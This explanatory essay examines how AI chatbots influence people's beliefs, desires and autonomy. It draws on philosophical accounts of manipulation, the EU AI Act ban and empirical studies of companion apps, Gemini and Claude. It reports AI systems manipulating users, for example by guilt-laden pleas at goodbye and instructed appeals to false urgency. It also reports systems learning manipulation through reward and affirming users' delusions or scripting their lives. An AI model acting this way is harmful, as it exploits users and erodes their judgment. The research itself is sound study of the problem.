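The 2024 model can't represent these views directly, because its scoring functions rate actions, not changes from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to rate those changes too. The man with the water target could then give a low score to being made anxious, whatever he thought about drinking more.

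Meta-preferences can change too, and an AI system might gradually persuade someone to welcome manipulation. Developers could guard against this by recording people's wishes before the system has had any influence, but treating that record as final could bind people to wishes they no longer hold. A woman from a strict religious community might ask an assistant never to show her anything that could weaken her faith, and an assistant that always obeyed would keep her from reconsidering. It would be better to let her withdraw the request at any time, provided the assistant hadn't been working to change her mind. If it had, she should first learn what it did and have a chance to discuss it with someone else.

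## Autonomy as freedom from manipulation

Meta-preferences are often about how a person is influenced. One version of the autonomy criterion makes the method of influence decisive, whatever the person prefers, and rules out any change caused by manipulation.

Suppose a health chatbot invents a frightening statistic to make a woman see her doctor, and the doctor finds a cancer early enough to cure it. She may be glad of the lie, but she can still complain that the chatbot manipulated her when it could have told her the truth and let her decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend probably did the right thing, but an honest method would have been better if he could have found one. Philosophers call such manipulation pro tanto wrong,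 meaning that the manipulation counts against the act even when other reasons outweigh it.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that people can fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology takes away people's autonomy needs separate evidence for that. If an app once tricks a man into staying up late, he can fairly complain about that evening, but he can still run his own life. A lasting loss of judgment, for instance through dependence on AI, would be more serious.

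### Four accounts of the fault

A man tells a companion chatbot that he is going to bed. It replies that it exists only for him and begs him not to leave, and he stays for another ten minutes. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what, if anything, makes this manipulative.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) object to hidden exploitation. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. The man can see the chatbot's plea but may not know its purpose. Perhaps the company tested fifty farewells and kept the one that most often stopped people leaving. If he doesn't know this and stays because leaving feels rude, the company has manipulated him. If he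 sees through the plea and stays anyway, Susser and colleagues would call it a failed attempt at manipulation, because he can take the influence into account when he decides.

That seems too generous to the company. Knowing that someone is playing on your guilt doesn't always make the guilt go away. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, but people commonly call them manipulation.

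Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doesn't think manipulation has to be secret. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he defined it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. The man's guilt falls short because, as far as anyone can tell, the chatbot won't miss him, and the chatbot induced that guilt whether or not he notices how. Nagging is harder to fit under this definition, since someone who gives in to it may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover people who give in to pressure against their own better judgment, which he regards as another kind of mistake. This would include a man who knows he should sleep but keeps chatting to stop the begging.

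Cass Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently appeal to a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The plea demands an immediate answer and gives the man nothing to think about, so it does badly by this standard. But how much appeal is sufficient is largely a matter of judgment. Sunstein now doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, though he thinks an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

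The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulators are careless. They choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A company that keeps the chatbot's plea because it lengthens conversations fits this description. If the chatbot had instead reminded the man that he still needed to set his alarm, it would also have kept him a little longer, but by pointing out a real reason to stay.

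| Account | The fault | The plea to stay | If the man sees through it but stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Hidden exploitation of a weakness | Manipulative if its purpose is hidden | Only an attempt |
| Noggle | A faulty state of mind, or a choice against one's better judgment | Manipulative if his guilt is misplaced | Manipulative if he stays against his better judgment |
| Sunstein | Too little appeal to reflection | Highly manipulative | Less so if he stops to think |
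| Klenk | Indifference to the person's reasons | Manipulative | Manipulative |

Unlike Tarsney's effect-based definition, all four accounts consider how the influence works.

### What happens when chatbots plead

Some companion apps use emotional manipulation when a user says goodbye. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* announces a 2026 talk by Julian De Freitas on research into this behaviour. The researchers had a language model play the user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases on average, while the sixth, the well-being app Flourish, never did.

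In one of the experiments that followed, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied its reply. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 42 seconds after a plea like the one above, and 98 seconds after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

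Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it. The needy plea made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hint, which had held people longest, had no significant effect on either. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, curiosity did less to keep people chatting when they perceived an intent to manipulate. This supports Susser and colleagues' view that hiding an influence makes it harder to resist. But the needy plea, which people could easily recognise, still kept them longer than a polite farewell.

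The researchers measured the technique and the change in behaviour, but not any resulting harm. An extra minute or so harms nobody, and the researchers didn't follow people long enough to see whether they lost sleep or neglected their friends.

### More manipulation, but not more effect

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured technique and effect separately for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the choice with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and for the rest they told it not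 to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. The manipulative version had a clearer advantage in some other tests. With investments, for example, it was better at strengthening views people already held.

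Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's view after such appeals, and more likely to do so after the model made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are exploratory correlations, so they don't show that the tactics caused the difference.

If what matters is the means of influence, the 8.8% figure is troubling whether or not those replies worked. The figure's accuracy depends on the second language model the researchers used to spot the tactics. The changes in belief are harder to interpret, because the model's ordinary arguments may have caused many of them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure of these changes persuasive efficacy.

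They also measured behaviour, for instance by asking people to give up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign group. But the groups, investments and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers point out that deliberately causing real harm would have been unethical. Like the research on goodbyes, these experiments can show that a model uses manipulative techniques and changes what people do, but not that this makes anyone's life worse.

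### Manipulation that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional, and Noggle's original definition requires an attempt. The company that tested fifty farewells meets both conditions. But a chatbot might learn to plead without anyone intending it to, much as models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends defining intent by behaviour, which doesn't require assuming that software has a mind. In the version it describes, a system intends an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and gains from it. During training, the gain would be a higher score.

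Developers could partly test this by retraining the chatbot without any reward for long conversations. If pleas fell from 30% of goodbyes to 3%, the reward was probably producing them. If they stayed at 30%, the chatbot may have picked up the habit from romantic fiction in its training data. A commenter on Nora Ammann's essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* draws a similar distinction between accidental side effects and influence that training rewards. Recommender systems that optimise only for the next click may make people's tastes more alike, but as an unplanned side effect, as with television.

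This distinction helps in finding out how to fix the chatbot, but the man who loses sleep may not care where the plea came from. Klenk's account seems better suited to his complaint, because a company that knows its chatbot pleads with people and doesn't change it is careless even if it never wanted the pleas. Noggle's idea can also work without intent if we judge by objective standards whether the man's guilt is misplaced, since the chatbot then doesn't need an opinion about whether he ought to feel guilty.

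### How a desire came about

Suppose that after several months the man wants the chatbot's company every evening and is happy about it. Perhaps no single message explains this desire, so some philosophers would examine its whole history.

John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to the process, and if they can reflect without interference. If the man would be appalled to learn that the app made itself seem distant whenever he was about to lose interest, his desire fails the test. It fails however much he enjoys the result, because this test, unlike most versions of endorsement on reflection, is about how the desire developed. But the app may also have made him more tolerant of such tactics, and so less likely to object to them.

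Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) includes a thought experiment about two philosophers. Ann is devoted to her work, while Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean has brainwashers give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight, and she wakes up wholeheartedly committed to philosophy. The two women now want the same things and approve of wanting them. Mele argues that only Ann is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

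This view of autonomy helps with Bob, the man an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist. His later approval can't justify the conversion if the system bypassed his judgment. Real cases are less clear, because chatbots usually change a person through conversation, in which the person's judgment plays some part. It is also hard to reconstruct how a desire developed over hundreds of conversations.

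Ammann considers a change in values illegitimate if something significantly impedes a person's ability to direct and correct it while it is happening. She thinks recommender systems often fail this test because users play little active part in how their values change, and the order in which a system presents items makes it harder for them to change direction.

Her test also covers cases that the definitions of manipulation might miss. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting someone's meals by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. It may not lie to him or pressure him, but he loses the chance to discover what else he might have liked.

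A company could check part of this test directly. Suppose 1,000 people tell a feed that they want to see less about gambling, and a month later 900 of them see as much as before. Those 900 plainly can't correct the feed's course, even if their wants have changed by then. A girl's unexpected love of maths passes the test more easily, provided she can question her new interest and drop it. The test needs care with irreversible choices, such as having a child. If the person directed such a change beforehand, being unable to go back doesn't make it illegitimate.

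### Harmless charm and honest ruin

Critics can object that these accounts count too many influences as manipulation. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of dressing smartly for an interview, which tells an employer little about what someone is like from day to day. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put people off smoking without teaching them anything new. If every influence that doesn't work through reasons is manipulation, both would count, and so would a chatbot's friendly greeting.

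In a 2025 book, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts that much of this is manipulation but denies that manipulation is typically bad, arguing that it helps people get along. Others presume that manipulation is wrong unless the context makes it acceptable, as it does for a feint in football. Noggle's account also excludes most charm, since a cheerful greeting doesn't usually give anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Sunstein's account is more vulnerable to the objection, although it makes manipulation a matter of degree and can treat a greeting as trivial. The objection is a good reason to avoid very broad definitions, but it doesn't show that the plea at bedtime is acceptable.

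A more serious problem is that the accounts also permit influence that ruins people. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot makes an honest case for investing, gives him accurate figures on how often restaurants fail, and tells him to think it over for a month. He invests and loses everything. Nobody hid anything from him or gave him a false belief, and he reflected at length on real reasons. He was not manipulated under any of the four accounts, though he is much worse off.

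The man is still worse off, even if a defender is right that he knowingly took a risk and so nobody wronged him. Anyone who wants to know whether AI advice harms people has to count his loss. In the policy conversations in Akbulut and colleagues' research, the model instructed not to deceive was about as persuasive as the one told to manipulate, which suggests that this matters in practice. Removing manipulation from a chatbot may therefore leave much of its power to change people's decisions.

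### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI system only if three conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must do so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
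- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Applying the rule therefore means judging whether the method is objectionable, comparing the person's behaviour with what they would otherwise have done, and assessing the harm. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues still described significant harm as a condition of the ban.

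The chatbot's plea might meet the first two conditions, but ten minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm. A companion that kept a depressed teenager awake every night for months might meet all three, because the guidelines take account of how effects accumulate and how vulnerable the person is. The invented cancer statistic would probably fall outside the prohibition if it was likely to do people good. The restaurant advice would also fall outside it because it involved no prohibited technique.

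The rule partly avoids the problem of intent by covering techniques that distort behaviour as well as those that aim to. The guidelines also note that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, for example by exploiting the human feedback in its training.

The harm requirement excludes charm and ordinary advertising from the ban, but it also makes the ban difficult to apply before a product is released. Experiments can show a manipulative technique and a change in behaviour, but evidence of significant harm will usually have to come from real users, some of whom the system may already have hurt.

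Franklin and colleagues argue that the ban also overlooks changes in what people want. They were criticising the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the final text still refers to behaviour, not preferences. They worry that a system could distort someone's preferences long before any harmful behaviour follows. For example, a feed might make gambling seem glamorous to a boy of 15 who places his first bet at 18. By then it would be hard to prove that the feed was responsible. They would therefore extend the ban to systems that purposefully and materially manipulate preferences.

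This is a real gap, but closing it would require regulators to estimate how the boy's tastes would have developed without the feed. Without a harm condition, the ban on manipulating preferences might also cover advertisements that make people want a particular brand of trainers. It would be more practical to keep the condition and let regulators act when a change in preferences is reasonably likely to lead to serious harm later. They could then intervene while the boy was still 15, if they had good evidence that feeds like his lead teenagers to gamble.

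## Autonomy as the ability to judge and act for oneself

A chatbot can be honest with a man, do exactly what he asks, and still leave him less able to run his own life. Suppose he asks it every evening how to handle his colleagues, and its advice is sound, but after a year he can't answer an awkward email without it. Nobody manipulated him, so the chatbot did nothing wrong according to the accounts of manipulation. A second test of autonomy is whether, after this influence, he can still form his own view of a situation, decide what matters to him and act on it.

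The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes authenticity (having one's own values and motives) from agency (having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Both depend on competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-control. Manipulation mainly damages authenticity, whereas the man with the emails has kept his values but lost some competence.

People can also become unwilling to judge for themselves even when they still can. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

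### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences.

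They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't really her view, which distorts her value judgment. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks, but let the chatbot write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment doesn't express her position, it distorts her action.

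The definition concerns what happens in one situation, not what the person can do afterwards. The woman could still write her own comment next time. Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes compound, because people who keep acting on distorted beliefs or borrowed values end up in circumstances that don't suit them. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from single conversations.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

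The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about his illness. The potential therefore exists even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations, about 110,000, from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. For actions, asking whether to send an email now or tomorrow counted as mild, and handing over decisions across many parts of life counted as severe.

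| Kind | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the middle one because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if the study's rate for severe cases applied.

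The cases clustered in personal subjects. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

Claude usually agreed with false beliefs that users already suspected were true, for instance that colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, and seldom invented new ones. It also made value judgments, calling people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It wrote complete romantic messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this. Anthropic's summary describes people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude obliging, which is why a test for manipulation would miss much of it.

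### Regret and approval

The clearest evidence of actual disempowerment comes from people who sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent these messages to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. Their reported comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". To protect privacy, a model produced these summaries with illustrative quotations, which may not be the users' exact words.

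Regret was much rarer among people who had adopted false beliefs. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of those beliefs, yet most kept believing them. There were no confirmed cases for value judgments, perhaps for a similar reason, since someone who adopts a chatbot's moral verdict may think it was always their own.

Users' ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, all three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation received above-average ratings. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

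Training a chatbot on such ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores replies during training on how helpful, honest and harmless they are. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the preference model made the problem neither worse nor better.

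Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models also make fewer basic errors for users to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

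### How far to trust the figures

Each transcript shows one conversation. The researchers can't see whether a man sent the message or regretted it a week later, so they think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low. They also can't see whether he talked to his sister the next day and changed his mind, so a conversation with severe potential for disempowerment may have had no effect.

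The ratings are rough too. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for beliefs, half the reported cases would be mistakes.

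The study has no comparison group, so its rates can't show whether people judge their relationships less well than they would have without Claude. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend who dislikes him and got a harsher verdict.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own models as raters, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations it used. But two of the four authors work elsewhere, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. The team also drew attention to users' approval of disempowering conversations, which a company mainly interested in good publicity would be unlikely to do.

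### GPS and borrowed words

Sharma and colleagues say that changing one's behaviour, deferring to others and losing a skill are not disempowering in themselves. Children rightly defer to their parents, and a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost little if he has GPS. A lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

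Defining autonomy as the ability to judge and act for oneself works well in the case of a woman who has followed GPS directions for ten years and can't cross her own city without them. She still chooses where to go and knows when she has arrived at the wrong place. Losing the ability to navigate makes her dependent on a charged phone, which is a nuisance but doesn't threaten her judgment. The same loss would be more serious for a mountain guide, who might have to bring people down without a signal.

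A man might have a chatbot write every message to his girlfriend. The rating instructions treat a single draft that he then makes his own as mild and a long series of scripts for his romantic life as severe, which is a sensible warning. But whether he is disempowered, on the paper's definition, depends largely on whether the messages express what he values. If they do, it is hard to fault any of them, although he may not know how to answer when she asks him in person what is wrong.

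The exception for important skills can cover him, because writing to her may have been how he worked out what he felt. But a method that looks for regrettable messages won't detect the loss until something goes wrong. He can still reject a draft, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over an AI-written text doesn't by itself give someone control over the action it carries out. He can read "I need some space" and find that it sounds right without having decided that he needs space.

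A simple check would be to ask him, before he sees a draft, what he wants to tell her. If he can answer, the chatbot is working more like a translator, and if he has dyslexia, it might help him speak for himself. If he could have answered a year ago but can't now, he has lost something that the driver has not.

Because the study focuses on values, it also leaves out most cases of lost learning. Under the instructions, the potential for distorted action is "none" if a student hands in a science paper written by AI, and mild if it is an ethics paper. Finding out what either student can still do alone requires an experiment.

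### Testing the assistants instead

Another approach is to test how assistants respond when a user's judgment is at stake. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, gave 25 language models 500 invented requests for each of six behaviours:

- asking clarifying questions
- respecting the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
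- refusing to stand in for a close personal or professional relationship

A second model scored each reply by starting at ten and deducting points. In one test, a student wanted help with a statistics problem but didn't want a direct explanation. A Claude model that replied with guiding questions scored ten, and an older one that explained the answer scored zero.

Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' values. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%, against 17.8% for xAI's) but worst at respecting users' values. The values tested were unusual, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and models lost marks for steering people towards conventional benefits like money. Newer models weren't reliably better. On relationships, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12%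 and 24%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

It is also debatable whether a higher score is always better. The 468 people who rated a sample of the replies often disagreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may reasonably prefer a lower-scoring assistant, since an experienced user may want a good guess immediately instead of a question. On important decisions, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended something, as a good friend often would.

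The benchmark measures replies to simulated users, so it can't show whether anyone becomes better or worse at making decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", which organisations could use to check whether staff depend too much on AI. Researchers could adapt the idea by randomly assigning people to spend six months either using a chatbot for personal advice or doing without it, then asking everyone to handle a realistic disagreement alone.

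### Choosing to depend

People often hand over decisions on purpose, and doing so can be an exercise of autonomy. A woman who hates investing might hire someone to manage her savings. A man recovering from depression might let an assistant plan his days for a month. The safety report points out that people delegate to AI because it is convenient, and that making them do without it would take those benefits away. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer.

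An assistant that refused all such requests would replace the user's judgment with its developer's. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) avoids this bias by testing for overprotection and coercive guidance as well as for encouraging dependence.

Still, a free choice at the start doesn't justify everything that follows. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all later choices. Depending on a chatbot is rarely so final, since anyone can close the app. But in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues' model rated severe for dependence, people asked whether to shower or eat first and worried about reaching their message limits. The investor can read her annual statement and change managers. Her choice to depend is a more convincing justification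 than theirs because she can reverse it and would notice a reason to. Anthropic's rule of allowing reliance that people would endorse on reflection also depends on their still being able to reflect.

Philosophers who hold relational accounts of autonomy question the ideal of self-sufficiency. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) brought together philosophers who stress that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. On this view, a man isn't less autonomous just because he talks his decisions over with his brother or a chatbot. The safety report also says that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence. Chatbots may offer some of that support. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026), they can reduce loneliness in the short term about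 as much as human interaction does, though companion apps carry significant risks of dependency.

On relational accounts, some kinds of dependence still undermine autonomy. Marina Oshana argues in *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) that someone who lives under another's control lacks autonomy even if she chose that life and likes it. Andrea Westlund, in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), asks instead whether a person is prepared to answer for her commitments when others question them. Suppose a man leaves his girlfriend after talking to a chatbot, and his brother asks why. He passes Westlund's test if he can give reasons and take his brother's doubts seriously, even if the chatbot first suggested those reasons, but he fails if he can only say that the chatbot called his girlfriend toxic.

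Depending on a chatbot also differs from depending on a brother because a company can change the chatbot's aims overnight. Those aims can also be hidden, though a brother's motives can be too. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a companion chatbot called Day. Participants shared control of the conversations with Day, setting boundaries while it steered. But the researchers had given Day a goal for each conversation, and told participants about those goals only in interviews afterwards.

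Whether a person has anyone else to turn to also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that the user's other sources of support had collapsed in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence. Some of these people may have withdrawn from friends because talking to Claude was easier. Others probably came to Claude because they had nobody, and losing it could leave them with no help in thinking things through.

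## Measuring whether people's lives go better

The man who lost his savings by following a chatbot's honest advice is worse off, even though nobody manipulated him and he can still think for himself. The welfare criterion counts that loss directly. Under its strictest form, a change is good or bad only because of its effect on how well a person's life goes. How much he changed, whether he approves and how the chatbot persuaded him matter only if they affect his welfare or are evidence about it. The criterion needs a theory of welfare. For example, a man who can no longer answer an awkward email without a chatbot, but always has one and doesn't mind, is worse off only if skill is good for people in itself.

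### Three theories and four measures

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Sampling people's mood through the day suits this view. An app asks them at several moments how they feel, so researchers don't have to rely on what they remember later.

Desire theorists think people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Two measures fit this view. One is a life-satisfaction survey, in which people judge their lives as a whole, presumably by comparing what they have with what they want. The other is the smallest payment they would accept to give something up. If a woman would accept no less than £30 to go without her AI assistant for a month, it is worth about £30 a month to her by her own preferences.

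Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Researchers can measure these with a medical examination, a test of skill or a count of the people someone sees in a week. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts.

| Measure | Theory that best supports it | How a companion app might raise it |
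|---|---|---|
| Mood through the day | Pleasure | By making a lonely evening pleasant |
| Life satisfaction | Satisfied desire | By leading the user to expect less of friends |
| Price to give it up | Satisfied desire | By becoming hard to do without |
| Health, skill or relationships | Objective goods | By helping a shy user phone a friend |

An app hasn't clearly helped someone if it makes them settle for less company or if they can't manage without it. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence of benefit until we know how the product achieved it.

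### One product, several verdicts

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 US ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to abstain for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Although most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company, loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some of them described asking friends or relatives for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood and general psychological well-being didn't change significantly.

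Someone who cares about relationships would conclude that these people were slightly better off without AI, while a hedonist would see no clear difference. An economist who went by price could say only that AI was worth up to $40 a week to them, because the trial excluded anyone who wanted more to give it up, and some might have done so for nothing. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but adjusting for this gave similar results.

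Measures can disagree because people get used to things. A man may be delighted at first with an assistant that saves him an hour a day. By the tenth week his mood may be back to normal, even though the assistant still saves him the same amount of time.

Present bias and social pressure can also distort prices. Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what is immediate, might lead a woman to demand £10 to go without a companion app tonight, though she would gladly have someone block it for the whole of next month. Social pressure might lead a programmer to refuse £200 a month to stop using AI because her colleagues would outpace her, even though she wishes the whole team would stop. Her price measures the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

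Products can also shape the preferences by which people judge them. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about a recent emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even for people who had first asked for a human. Part of the effect was probably learning, since people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. But a company that judges its product by what users want after using it will also count preferences the product created as evidence of its value.

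### Advice that people followed

The trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues shows how far behaviour can change without a measurable change in welfare. In July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,302 participants, broadly representative of the UK population, to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps or included personal details. In the ninth, the control, people discussed hobbies. A second model screened the replies and blocked any that seemed harmful.

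Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. In the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies, 59.5% did. In the first group, giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

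The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on matters such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the scores of people who had discussed a problem had fallen by 0.09 points relative to the control group. By the follow-up the gap was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply be more willing to change their lives.

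This null result is good evidence against a large average effect. Combined scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the interval includes only small differences between discussing a problem and discussing a hobby. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the advice was good. If the advice raised the scores of one person in twenty by 0.5 and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.025, which is within the interval. Some benefits also take longer to appear. A woman who finally has a mole checked may be no happier three weeks later but much better off in ten years.

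The trial also can't show what happens to people who ask for advice every day or who are already in crisis, because it tested only one conversation per person, with members of the general public. Newer OpenAI models have superseded GPT-4o, and they may give better advice or be better at getting people to follow bad advice. A product designed for well-being may do better than a general chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that students' loneliness fell faster with the Flourish app than without it.

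### Wanting a companion without liking it

Usage figures don't distinguish between liking an AI companion and wanting it. Psychologists separate the two because a gambler, for example, may feel driven to play a game he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can similarly come to want an AI companion they no longer enjoy.

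The researchers altered an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. Adding the vector made the model warm, so that it joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to the model at one of five vector strengths for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions after a month without the AI.

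In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers who rely on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy such a model later.

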